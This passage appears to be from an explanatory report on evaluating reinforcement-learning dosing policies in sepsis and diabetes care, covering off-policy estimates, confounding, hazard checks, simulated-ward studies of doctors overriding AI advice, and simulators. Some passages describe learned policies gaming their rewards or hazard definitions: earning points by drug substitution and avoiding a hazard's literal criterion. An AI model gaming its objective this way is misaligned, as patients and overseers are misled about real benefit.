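$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

If ten patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 10. If one patient has a weight of 91 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 100² / (91² + 9), or about 1.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that one patient's outcome.

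Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. They call this number the effective sample size, though the formula above would give 25 at most. If 20 of 25 equally weighted patients survived, the 95% interval for the policy's death rate would run from about 9% to 39%. The actual death rate in the data was 21%, so the estimate would be consistent with the policy either halving deaths or nearly doubling them.

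The 25 patients weren't typical either. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for all patients, because a short stay gives the policy and the clinicians fewer chances to disagree. So we can learn little from the estimate about patients who spend days in intensive care, for whom a better sequence of doses might matter most.

This problem arises even for a policy based on ordinary practice. Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy that always takes the clinicians' most common action in each state. No policy with one fixed dose per state can be closer to what clinicians do, but only 167 patients were treated in line with it throughout.

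The non-inferiority trial described earlier needed 4,000 patients in each group for a margin of 3 percentage points. With 70% agreement at each of 13 steps, researchers would need records of about 413,000 patients to find 4,000 whose treatment matched the policy throughout, compared with the 17,083 patients whose records were used to train the AI Clinician.

### Policies that looked better than they were

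Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Suppose 1,000 very sick patients got high doses and 400 died, while 5 got almost nothing and 1 died. A standard algorithm would compare death rates of 40% and 20% and choose minimal treatment, based on only five patients who may have been lucky or less sick than their records suggest.

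They saw a different failure when an algorithm's only decision was when to put patients on a ventilator. It recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it could identify patients who needed more care but had no other treatment to recommend. The overuse disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

The policies also depended heavily on apparently minor choices in how researchers grouped patients. Researchers often use a clustering algorithm to reduce thousands of patients to a manageable number of states. The algorithm groups similar patients, beginning from a random starting point. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and trained a policy, then repeated this four times on the same data with different random starts. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters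 instead of 100, agreement fell to 14%.

Some of these disagreements may have been between neighbouring doses, which would matter less. But comparing clinicians with one run of such an algorithm provides little evidence about the next run. A hospital that retrained its policy on the same records could get quite different advice.

An alternative to importance sampling is to build a model from the records of how patients move between states after each dose, and calculate the policy's value in the model. This uses every patient, so its estimates vary much less. It was also far too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues discounted rewards by 0.95 per step, so a death rate of $m$ gives a value of roughly

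$$V \approx 0.95^{13}\,\bigl(100(1-m) - 100m\bigr)$$

At the actual death rate of 21%, this value is about 30, which matches the estimate for the clinicians. With no deaths, it would be about 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. To reach that, every patient would have to survive and the average stay would have to shrink from 13 steps to about 7, which no drug regimen for sepsis achieves.

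The learning algorithm searches for the doses with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick those that the model overrates. Researchers who then use the same model to judge the policy repeat the error. Simulators learned from records can also have this problem.

Importance sampling did not establish whether the learned policy was better than the clinicians. The basic estimates varied greatly and were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Researchers therefore often use weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within a realistic range but introduces some bias. The learned policy appeared better than the clinicians under one weighted method, which also used a model to reduce the variation. It did not have this advantage under another weighted method, which used no model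 and ranked never treating anybody above every other policy.

### Confounding in treatment records

The policy of never treating anyone did well because the only patients whose treatment matched it were those whom clinicians had left untreated throughout, and these were the healthier ones. This is confounding, in which something that affects both the treatment and the outcome makes the treatment look better or worse than it is. Researchers can adjust for what the hospital recorded, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, but not for a clinician's impression that a patient looks worse than would be expected from those measurements.

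In a hypothetical example, 200 patients have the same recorded state, and the drug they might receive has no effect. To the clinician at the bedside, 100 of them look worse, and 50% of this group will die regardless of treatment. The other 100 look better, and 10% of them will die. The clinician gives the drug to 80 patients in the first group and 20 in the second.

| | Looked worse | Looked better | Deaths |
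|---|---|---|---|
| Got the drug | 80 patients, 40 die | 20 patients, 2 die | 42 of 100 |
| Didn't get it | 20 patients, 10 die | 80 patients, 8 die | 18 of 100 |

In the records, a drug that has no effect appears to more than double the death rate. Importance sampling gives each untreated patient a weight of 2 and estimates that 18% of patients would die if nobody got the drug, when the true figure is 30%. More data can help when the effective sample size is small, but it would not fix this error. A million patients would produce the same wrong estimate with a much narrower confidence interval.

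No statistical test can show that researchers have recorded every confounder. Gottesman and colleagues advise asking clinicians what information guides their decisions and checking that it is in the data. Information that the hospital measured may still be missing from the state, because a summary of the last four hours leaves out what happened to the patient before then.

Much of the recorded state may be guesswork too. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had to fill in missing values for two-thirds of the 21,595 patients in their larger database. For half of those patients, at least 87% of the data came from values recorded at other times. Staff commonly measure some things only occasionally, so two patients in the "same" state may have been in quite different conditions.

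### Newer policies, old difficulties

Researchers now use better learning algorithms and often report effective sample sizes, but the estimates can still disagree about whether the policy beats clinicians. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to choose doses of dexmedetomidine, a sedative that may help prevent the acute confusion that many intensive care patients develop. They evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling and with fitted-Q evaluation. Fitted-Q evaluation trains a model to predict the future reward of each dose in each state, working backwards and using the prediction for each step to make the one before it. Higher returns in the table are better.

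| Data and method | Effective sample | Learned policy (95% interval) | Clinicians (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data, fitted-Q | Not applicable | 0.39 (0.36 to 0.42) | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.03) |
| Development data, importance sampling | 3.33 of 2,531 | −0.48 (−3.20 to 1.22) | 0.28 (0.25 to 0.31) |
| Second hospital, fitted-Q | Not applicable | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) | −0.44 (−0.47 to −0.40) |
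| Second hospital, importance sampling | 8.00 of 274 | 0.92 (0.01 to 2.67) | −0.25 (−0.36 to −0.14) |

On the development data, fitted-Q evaluation favours the policy and importance sampling favours the clinicians. The importance sampling estimate relies on the equivalent of three or four admissions. The fitted-Q intervals are narrow, but they reflect only chance variation between patients, not errors in the model's predictions about doses that clinicians rarely gave.

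The clinicians' column offers a check on this. Estimating the clinicians' own value needs no reweighting, so the importance sampling figure of 0.28 should be the average observed return. Fitted-Q evaluation gave the same clinicians −0.05. Across five subsets of the data, Lee and colleagues report importance sampling figures for clinicians between 0.27 and 0.29, while the fitted-Q figures range from −0.57 to 0.44. If both methods were measuring the same return, fitted-Q evaluation was quite inaccurate about the one policy whose results are known. Lee and colleagues conclude that their policy needs further off-policy evaluation, which seems right.

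Other researchers have continued to rely on fitted-Q evaluation alone. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, estimated a value of 1.94 for their steroid-dosing policy and 1.84 for clinicians. Their reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and one version added bonuses of up to 0.15 a day for improvements in organ function and blood sugar. In their main database 38.6% of patients died, so the average reward from survival was about 0.23. Seven days of the largest possible bonuses would raise this to only 1.28. The clinicians' estimate therefore looks too high under either reward, and it's hard to put much weight on a difference of 0.10 when that estimate seems to be off by more than 0.5.

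A policy may also look good because researchers test it on the same patients it learned from. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*. They studied 2,415 patients with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. All had started norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. The researchers derived a small decision tree from the patients' records to choose whether to add vasopressin, epinephrine or nothing.

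When the tree was evaluated on the patients used to build it, its estimated death rate was 27.9%, compared with 47.3% under the clinicians' treatment. The tree was then evaluated with cross-fitting, in which the patients were split into five groups and each group was used to test a tree built on the other four. The estimated death rate under the tree rose to 37.9%, so about half of its apparent 19-point advantage came from testing the policy on its own training data.

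The remaining 9 points are doubtful as well. Giving everyone epinephrine had a slightly lower estimated death rate, 37.0%, than following the tree. In a second database, the estimated benefit of epinephrine disappeared, though the interval ranged from 26 points fewer deaths to 28 points more. When the researchers resampled their patients, no variable was chosen for the tree's first question more than about 20% of the time. A few thousand records weren't enough even for this problem, which is much easier than the AI Clinician's because it involves one decision instead of thirteen. Zhang and colleagues present the tree as a summary of their data, not as a rule for treating patients.

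### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

The most ambitious recent attempt is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), which studied when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Its only decision each hour, for up to 120 hours, was whether to start vasopressin. They tested it on three outside datasets, with 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals.

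The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5, and while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Weighted importance sampling estimated that the policy would do better than clinicians overall, but in the 628 California patients held back for testing, the interval was wide enough to include a large advantage for clinicians.

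The main result comes from a different calculation. For every hour, the researchers noted whether the clinicians' action matched the policy's, then compared the odds of death, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching the policy was associated with 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the outside patients died. If the association were causal and applied to everyone, that death rate would fall to roughly 35%, a remarkably large drop from changing only when doctors start one drug.

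This resembles the comparison of matching doses that misled earlier researchers, but is considerably better. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted hour by hour for the patient's condition. They also ran checks where a valid method should find no effect, such as whether matching the policy predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and found none. The more familiar bias would also work against their result, since clinicians tend to add vasopressin when a patient is getting worse, which makes the drug look harmful.

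But other confounders could bias the estimate in the policy's favour. A team that gives antibiotics promptly and watches its patients closely may also start vasopressin early, and those patients may survive because of the antibiotics. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that OVISS had no data on antibiotics, bacterial culture results, or whether doctors had dealt with the source of the infection.

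The E-value measures how strong such a confounder would need to be. For a risk ratio RR above 1 (researchers invert a ratio below 1), it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

Death was common in these patients, so the usual approximation to the risk ratio is the square root of the odds ratio, which is 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted. The E-value is then 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46, as Kalimouttou and colleagues report. A confounder associated with both matching the policy and survival, each by a risk ratio of 1.46, could explain the whole result. For the weaker end of the interval, an odds ratio of 0.91, the same formula gives about 1.27. Prompt, appropriate antibiotics could plausibly have an effect of this size, though nobody has shown that they do in these data.

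The result was also sensitive to the researchers' choices. It lost statistical significance when they used two-hour time steps instead of one-hour steps, and when they weighted every part of the reward equally. A hospital should therefore be cautious about relying on it.

The reward itself is questionable because the policy could earn points without saving anybody. According to Murray and colleagues, the reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 point for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose, so twenty reductions over a long stay would roughly cancel out a death. Trials have shown that vasopressin lowers the need for drugs like norepinephrine, so the policy could earn these points by replacing norepinephrine with vasopressin. However, the estimated advantage also appeared when Kalimouttou and colleagues looked only at the mortality part of the reward.

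OVISS compared its policy with written rules as well as with clinicians, and the policy did better. But Murray and colleagues object that the rules were unrealistically slow. One called for vasopressin only once norepinephrine reached 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, although current guidelines note that some doctors add it at 0.25 to 0.5. Comparing the policy with a rule that starts vasopressin at 0.25 would have been fairer, and would also have shown whether the policy's hourly judgements improve on simply starting earlier.

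Other studies also make the OVISS estimate look optimistic. Murray and colleagues report that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. Zhang and colleagues, using one of the same databases as OVISS, found no benefit from adding vasopressin within the first three hours. These results don't refute OVISS, which concerns when to give the drug to individual patients. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

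A randomised trial could at least show whether earlier vasopressin helps. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes one that compares starting the drug at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 with starting it at 0.4. Neither group follows the OVISS policy, so a better result at the lower threshold would support starting vasopressin earlier, as OVISS generally recommends, but would not show that hospitals need a learned policy to do so.

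### The cost of staying close to clinicians

Hospital records give a fairly precise estimate for a policy that usually does what clinicians do, because many patient histories match it, but such a policy has little room to improve on their care. A policy that departs from clinicians' decisions often enough to save many lives matches hardly any histories, so the estimate depends on a few unusual patients or on a model's rough predictions. Kalimouttou and colleagues found that even when the policy they studied and the clinicians both started vasopressin, they did so in the same hour for only 14% of patients.

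Gottesman and colleagues recommend accepting this limit by considering only actions that clinicians have taken often enough to evaluate, and by preferring policies that resemble current practice. In their view, researchers may be able to learn from records which of the treatments in use work best, but can't discover a brilliant one that nobody has tried. A policy could also offer several acceptable doses with different levels of confidence, so that more patient histories match it and the clinician makes the final choice.

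Some learning algorithms impose this restraint. Liu and colleagues trained one model to imitate physicians' ventilator settings and let the policy choose only among settings that physicians were reasonably likely to use. This reduces the risk of absurd advice for the sickest patients but doesn't remove confounding, because the policy still learns from choices that physicians made for reasons missing from the records.

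Evaluating a policy that changes only the first dose and leaves the rest to clinicians helps more. If clinicians already chose the policy's first dose for 20% of patients, 771 of Gottesman's 3,855 test patients would match it, however long they stayed. That might be enough to detect a large effect, if the records include whatever led clinicians to choose the dose. But a hospital would learn only about the first dose.

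A policy that stays close to clinicians' decisions also stays close to the particular clinicians in its training data. The AI Clinician was compared with the average of all the decisions in its records, good and bad, and its training data came from Boston hospitals more than a decade ago. A policy that beats that average may do no better than a competent doctor today.

The same limit applies when a policy moves to another part of the hospital. Patients in an emergency department may have had few tests, and staff send many of them home or to an ordinary ward. Records that begin in intensive care omit those patients. In *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a separate policy on data that began when patients arrived at 14 Pennsylvania hospitals. Researchers can train and evaluate a policy on the early decisions in these data,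 which intensive care records don't include.

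## Sepsis: hazard tests, clinician review and bedside trials

Researchers can't yet tell from hospital records whether the AI Clinician would save lives, but they can see which doses it would recommend. Some doses are dangerous enough for a doctor to reject without knowing what happened to the patient, so researchers can count how often the system recommends them without estimating mortality. A group at Imperial College London, including some of the AI Clinician's developers, started with this count. They then tested how doctors respond to unsafe advice and planned studies on real wards.

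### Four hazards that a program can check

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) adapted a safety engineering method that derives safety requirements from the harms a system could cause. They used expert opinion and published research to choose four hazards involving too much or too little fluid or vasopressor. For each hazard, they specified a patient's condition and a dose that would be dangerous in that condition, using only measurements in the records.

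| Patient's condition | Hazardous dose | How often clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 decisions (54%) |
| Blood pressure above 95 | The highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Blood pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Blood pressure of 75 or more, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The highest fluid dose, over 240 ml an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

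Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs more fluid.

The test program looks up the policy's dose for each recorded patient and checks it against the table. It can use every relevant record, whether or not the clinicians followed the policy, whereas Gottesman's estimate of survival relied on about 25 patients.

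The AI Clinician chose the hazardous dose less often than clinicians did in three of the four situations. The exception was the third row, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. That row has only 661 decisions, so the difference would have had to be about 5 percentage points to reach significance, while less than 1 point would have been enough in the first row. The researchers' test treats decisions as independent, although one patient may contribute many of them, so the real uncertainty is greater.

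Overall, Festor and colleagues counted 20,079 hazardous recommendations by the AI Clinician and 21,489 hazardous decisions by clinicians, a difference of about 7%. (The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, so either some decisions met two definitions or the published total is slightly off.)

The clinicians' figures raise doubts about the definitions. In more than half of the decisions about very low blood pressure, they gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Intensive care doctors probably weren't endangering these patients half the time. The untreated patients tended to have less organ failure, so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate a low reading in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some were probably dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, although the researchers tried to exclude them. A policy could therefore beat clinicians on this test partly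 by treating patients who didn't need treatment.

### Training on the hazard list

Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician to avoid the four hazards. The new reward still depended on survival, but it also subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the training data met one of the hazard definitions. The researchers found this amount by trial and error. If death still scored −100 and survival +100, the penalties for seven such decisions would total 210 points, slightly more than the 200-point difference between survival and death.

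The retrained policy recommended hazardous doses 18,929 times, 12% less often than clinicians chose them. That is a modest improvement for a policy trained to avoid such doses. The improvement may be small because the AI Clinician recommends the same dose for all patients in the same state. If the retrained version does too, it can't precisely apply a blood pressure limit in states that include patients both above and below the limit.

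The hazard list is a weaker test of the retrained policy than of the original. The original had learned nothing from the list, so its low count came from dosing more sensibly in general. As with Hawk's retest, the developers had already used the test to make changes, and they also counted hazards in the training data. A low count now shows mainly that the training worked. A few lines of code that blocked the four combinations would bring the count to zero without improving any other dose.

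A policy can also avoid the hazards as defined without removing the danger. The retrained version recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which Festor and colleagues interpret as a possible correction for untreated low blood pressure. But the first hazard applies only when the patient gets no vasopressor, so even the smallest dose avoids the penalty, whether or not it raises the pressure enough. A fairer retest would use new patients and hazards not used in training, such as one that Festor and colleagues mention, giving rapid infusions of fluid to patients with heart failure.

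They also report that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly, but this claim depends on off-policy evaluation, which gave estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. On a scale that ends at 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, which is no more believable than the inflated estimates Gottesman found.

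### Doctors and unsafe advice

Hospitals would probably use such a system to advise doctors, who could reject a bad dose. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard on 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. The ward had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

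Each doctor saw six patients and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, before and after seeing advice on a screen. The doctors believed that an AI system had produced the advice, but the researchers had made it up. The advice was safe for four patients, but for the other two it was an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

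The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or about 63 of 76. The study's headline figure of 92% also counts cases where a doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected these doses, which is reasonable, but no senior doctor took part in the decisions. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe doses.

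Access to a colleague seems to have been the most useful protection. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice, compared with 36% after safe advice. Junior doctors, with less than five years' experience in intensive care, asked for one in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. The juniors stopped slightly fewer unsafe doses themselves (79% against 83%) but stopped or escalated slightly more (94% against 91%), though neither difference was statistically significant.

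The AI system's explanations of its advice did not appear to help. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) found that the 19 doctors whose gaze could be tracked looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra looks went to the recommended dose. The sample was too small to rule out some extra attention to the explanations. Doctors rated the explanations as useful, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them.

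The researcher playing the nurse also tried to persuade each doctor to accept one of the unsafe doses. Two of the 38, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

### The supervising doctor as a safeguard

Doctors failed to stop about one in six extreme doses, even in conditions that made them easier to catch. The doctors knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients, they had no time pressure, and the researchers asked them about every dose. On a busy ward, after weeks of good advice from the system, a tired doctor might check less carefully. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such extreme doses may also have inflated the rate at which doctors stopped them.

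False alarms are also a problem. Suppose that 1 in 100 recommendations is unsafe and that doctors react as they did in the simulation. Among 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and about 287 of the 990 safe ones, so 97% of their interventions would be against safe advice. Patients whose doctors reject a safe dose would presumably get ordinary care, which may do no harm, but the hospital would lose much of any benefit the policy offered.

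Smaller errors would be harder to notice because doctors disagree so much about doses. In Nagendran and colleagues' data, a doctor's initial fluid dose differed from the group's mean for the same patient by an average of 217 ml an hour, so a supervisor can hardly recognise an error of 100 ml an hour.

Advice may influence doctors even when they distrust it. They changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors who changed their doses the most tended to ask for help, so the senior colleague's role is again important.

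Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original clinicians' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians its advice on six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. Those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose it only 42.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments.

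This is a good reason to test the doctor and the system together. But 44% of the decisions were still not optimal, so the doctor's supervision reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. If a policy is better than clinicians, some of its best advice will also look wrong to them. A doctor who blocks every unfamiliar dose will then prevent improvements on current practice as well as mistakes.

### Shadow mode and the bedside pilot

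The next step was to use the AI Clinician on current patients. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* is the registry entry for XP1, a shadow-mode study in two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in London. The treating doctors would not see the AI Clinician's recommendations. Off-duty intensive care doctors would look at batches of patient data, choose doses, see the AI Clinician's doses and choose again. They would also rate each AI dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The recruitment target was 15.

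Such a study can show whether the AI Clinician works with the incomplete records of a present-day London hospital. The ratings matter more than the planned median difference between the AI's doses and the doctors', because the median can be zero even if a few doses are very wrong. But as in air traffic control, shadow mode can't show what would have happened if someone had followed the system's advice.

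Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a pilot that would put the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units, three at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London's. Doctors would say whether each dose seemed appropriate, whether it would change their prescription and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. The other main measures are practical, such as delays, crashes, missing data and how often doctors use the system.

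Imperial College London planned a study of 64 doctors and patients in total, with no comparison group. This design suits a feasibility study, but the sample is far too small to detect a change in mortality. The developers have estimated that the AI Clinician could reduce deaths by a tenth. If 20% of patients die now, a randomised trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%.

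The pilot was due to end in June 2023, but Imperial College London last updated the pilot's registry entry in February of that year, and the registry now lists its status as unknown. According to the XP2 entry, the investigators have already carried out XP1, but the entry gives no figures. As of early October 2026, Imperial doesn't appear to have published results from either study. The AI Clinician's reported advantage over clinicians therefore still comes from old records.

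### The Clinician Turing Test

A group led from the University of Pennsylvania has designed a different test for its AI ventilator assistant, AVA, which recommends treatment for ventilated patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The test's name refers to Alan Turing's proposal that a judge try to tell a machine from a person by their written answers.

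Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, plan to recruit 350 critical care clinicians from six American hospitals. Each clinician will read descriptions of nine real patients, each with a treatment plan chosen at random to be either AVA's or the treatment the patient actually received. The clinicians will guess which it is and rate the plan's safety and appropriateness. The researchers expected results in 2026.

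Clinicians who can't tell the difference will be right about half the time. AVA passes if an equivalence test shows that the clinicians' accuracy is close enough to 50%. Angeli Gazola and colleagues would regard a pass as a strong early signal of safety and appropriateness.

But a plan can look human because it repeats a human mistake. In Festor's records, clinicians gave the highest fluid dose in 37% of decisions about patients who already had too much fluid. If that was dangerous, a policy that did the same would still look human, while one that never did it might be recognized as artificial. The test measures resemblance to current practice, so passing it is reassuring only to the extent that current practice is safe.

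AVA could also pass despite a serious error. Suppose the researchers accept any accuracy within 5 percentage points of 50% (an invented margin), and one of AVA's nine plans is so dangerous that every clinician recognises it as a machine's. If the other eight are indistinguishable from real treatment, clinicians shown AVA's plans will be right five times in nine, or 55.6%. Those shown real treatment will be right half the time, so the overall accuracy will be 52.8%. With 3,150 independent judgements, the 95% interval would run from about 51.0% to 54.5%, and AVA would pass because this lies within the accepted range of 45% to 55%.

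The planned analysis allows for differences between patients, which would widen this interval. The safety ratings should reveal such a plan, and may be more informative to a hospital than the guesses. But there are only nine plans, so even if none were dangerous, AVA could still be producing dangerous plans for up to 28% of similar patients.

### From the hazard list to a randomised trial

The table orders these designs by what each can add to the ones above it.

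| Design | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|
| Hazard list applied to old records | How often the policy recommends doses that experts ruled out in advance |
| Clinicians' review of written cases, including the Turing test | Faults that nobody thought to put on the list |
| Simulated ward | Whether a doctor at a bedside stops unsafe advice |
| Shadow mode | How the system handles current patients and gaps in their records |
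| Bedside pilot | Whether doctors on duty use the advice and change their prescriptions |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better |

A bedside trial can contradict encouraging results from hazard tests and clinician review. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports a randomised trial of a generative AI tool for frontline clinicians. The tool was safe and improved the quality of their decisions, but it didn't significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Primary care patients are much less likely to die than patients with sepsis, so better decisions may have had less room to improve outcomes. A sepsis policy would still need its own trial to show that doses that look better in earlier tests also save lives.

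## Insulin dosing: simulators that share the experts' model

Diabetes researchers, unlike sepsis researchers, have a trusted simulator for testing a policy before a trial. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients inject insulin or wear a pump. Glucose responds to a dose within hours, and a sensor under the skin can record it every few minutes, which makes the disease much easier to model than sepsis. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over the years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures and death.

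*GUIDE* (2026), a paper on learned advice for people with type 1 diabetes, reports that researchers develop and test most reinforcement learning algorithms for insulin dosing in the UVA/Padova simulator, which comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. These policies often beat standard therapy in the simulator. But the simulator's builders and the clinicians who set standard therapy share some assumptions, so a comparison inside the simulator can't reveal errors in those assumptions.

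### The standard bolus calculation

Patients need a steady background supply of insulin, called basal insulin, and a larger dose, or bolus, with each meal. The standard rule for the bolus is

$$\text{bolus} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{CR} + \frac{G - G_{\text{target}}}{CF} - IOB$$

The carbohydrate ratio, $CR$, is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor, $CF$, is how far one unit lowers glucose, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). $G$ is the current glucose level, and $IOB$, or insulin on board, is insulin from earlier doses that is still active. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simple version of $IOB$, in which a quarter of each dose wears off every hour, so none remains after four hours.

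Suppose a patient is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, has a glucose level of 220 with a target of 120, and took 4 units two hours ago. With a carbohydrate ratio of 10 and a correction factor of 50, the meal needs 6 units and the correction needs 2. Because 2 units of the earlier dose are still active, the bolus is 6 units rather than 8.

*The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that clinicians set the two ratios from the patient's history and habits and from their own experience. One rule of thumb, the 1700 rule, calculates the correction factor by dividing 1,700 by the patient's total daily insulin, which gives 50 for someone who uses 34 units a day.

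The formula treats the correction factor as fixed, although a unit of insulin can lower glucose much more after exercise than at rest. Clinicians know this and may advise smaller doses around exercise, but the formula still uses whatever correction factor someone has entered.

### Inside the simulator

The simulator follows glucose through two compartments. One represents the blood and the tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and the other represents slower tissues such as muscle. If $G_p$ and $G_t$ are the amounts of glucose in each, then

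$$\frac{dG_p}{dt} = EGP + R_a - U_{ii} - E - k_1G_p + k_2G_t$$

$$\frac{dG_t}{dt} = -U_{id} + k_1G_p - k_2G_t$$

The liver releases glucose at rate $EGP$, and meals add it at rate $R_a$ after passing through a simulated stomach and gut. The brain and red blood cells use it at a constant rate, $U_{ii}$, and the kidneys remove some, $E$, when blood glucose is very high. Tissues use glucose with the help of insulin at rate $U_{id}$. The terms with $k_1$ and $k_2$ move glucose between the compartments.

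In the simulator, injected insulin moves from under the skin into two other compartments, the plasma and the liver. After a delay, it reduces the liver's glucose output and increases the tissues' use of glucose. The size of this effect depends on how much glucose is present, so the simulator isn't simply a restatement of the clinicians' formula, in which each unit of insulin lowers glucose by a fixed amount.

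A virtual patient is a set of values for the model's parameters, such as insulin sensitivity and how fast the stomach empties. The original simulator has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. It also simulates glucose sensor errors and insulin pump delays.

These patients began as adjusted versions of people without diabetes. Visentin says in his doctoral thesis that the builders based the glucose model on data from 204 healthy people. Dalla Man and colleagues add that the builders had reliable data on how the parameters vary together only for healthy people. The builders kept that variation and changed some of the averages, for instance by making children more sensitive to insulin.

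*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the UVA/Padova simulator, the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. To correct this, Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues gave 20 patients identical meals at all three times and identified seven daily patterns of insulin sensitivity. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* (Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that includes variation within the day and extends the simulator's validity from a single meal to a single day.

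### What the US regulator accepted

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of artificial pancreas systems, in which a program adjusts a pump's insulin according to sensor readings. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that three months later the agency allowed a human trial of such a system based on simulated tests alone. The developers could skip animal testing but still had to run the human trial.

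Kovatchev and colleagues, who built the simulator, warned that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in people. They called simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials but not a substitute for them, and said it would be premature to claim that the simulator had an FDA approval label.

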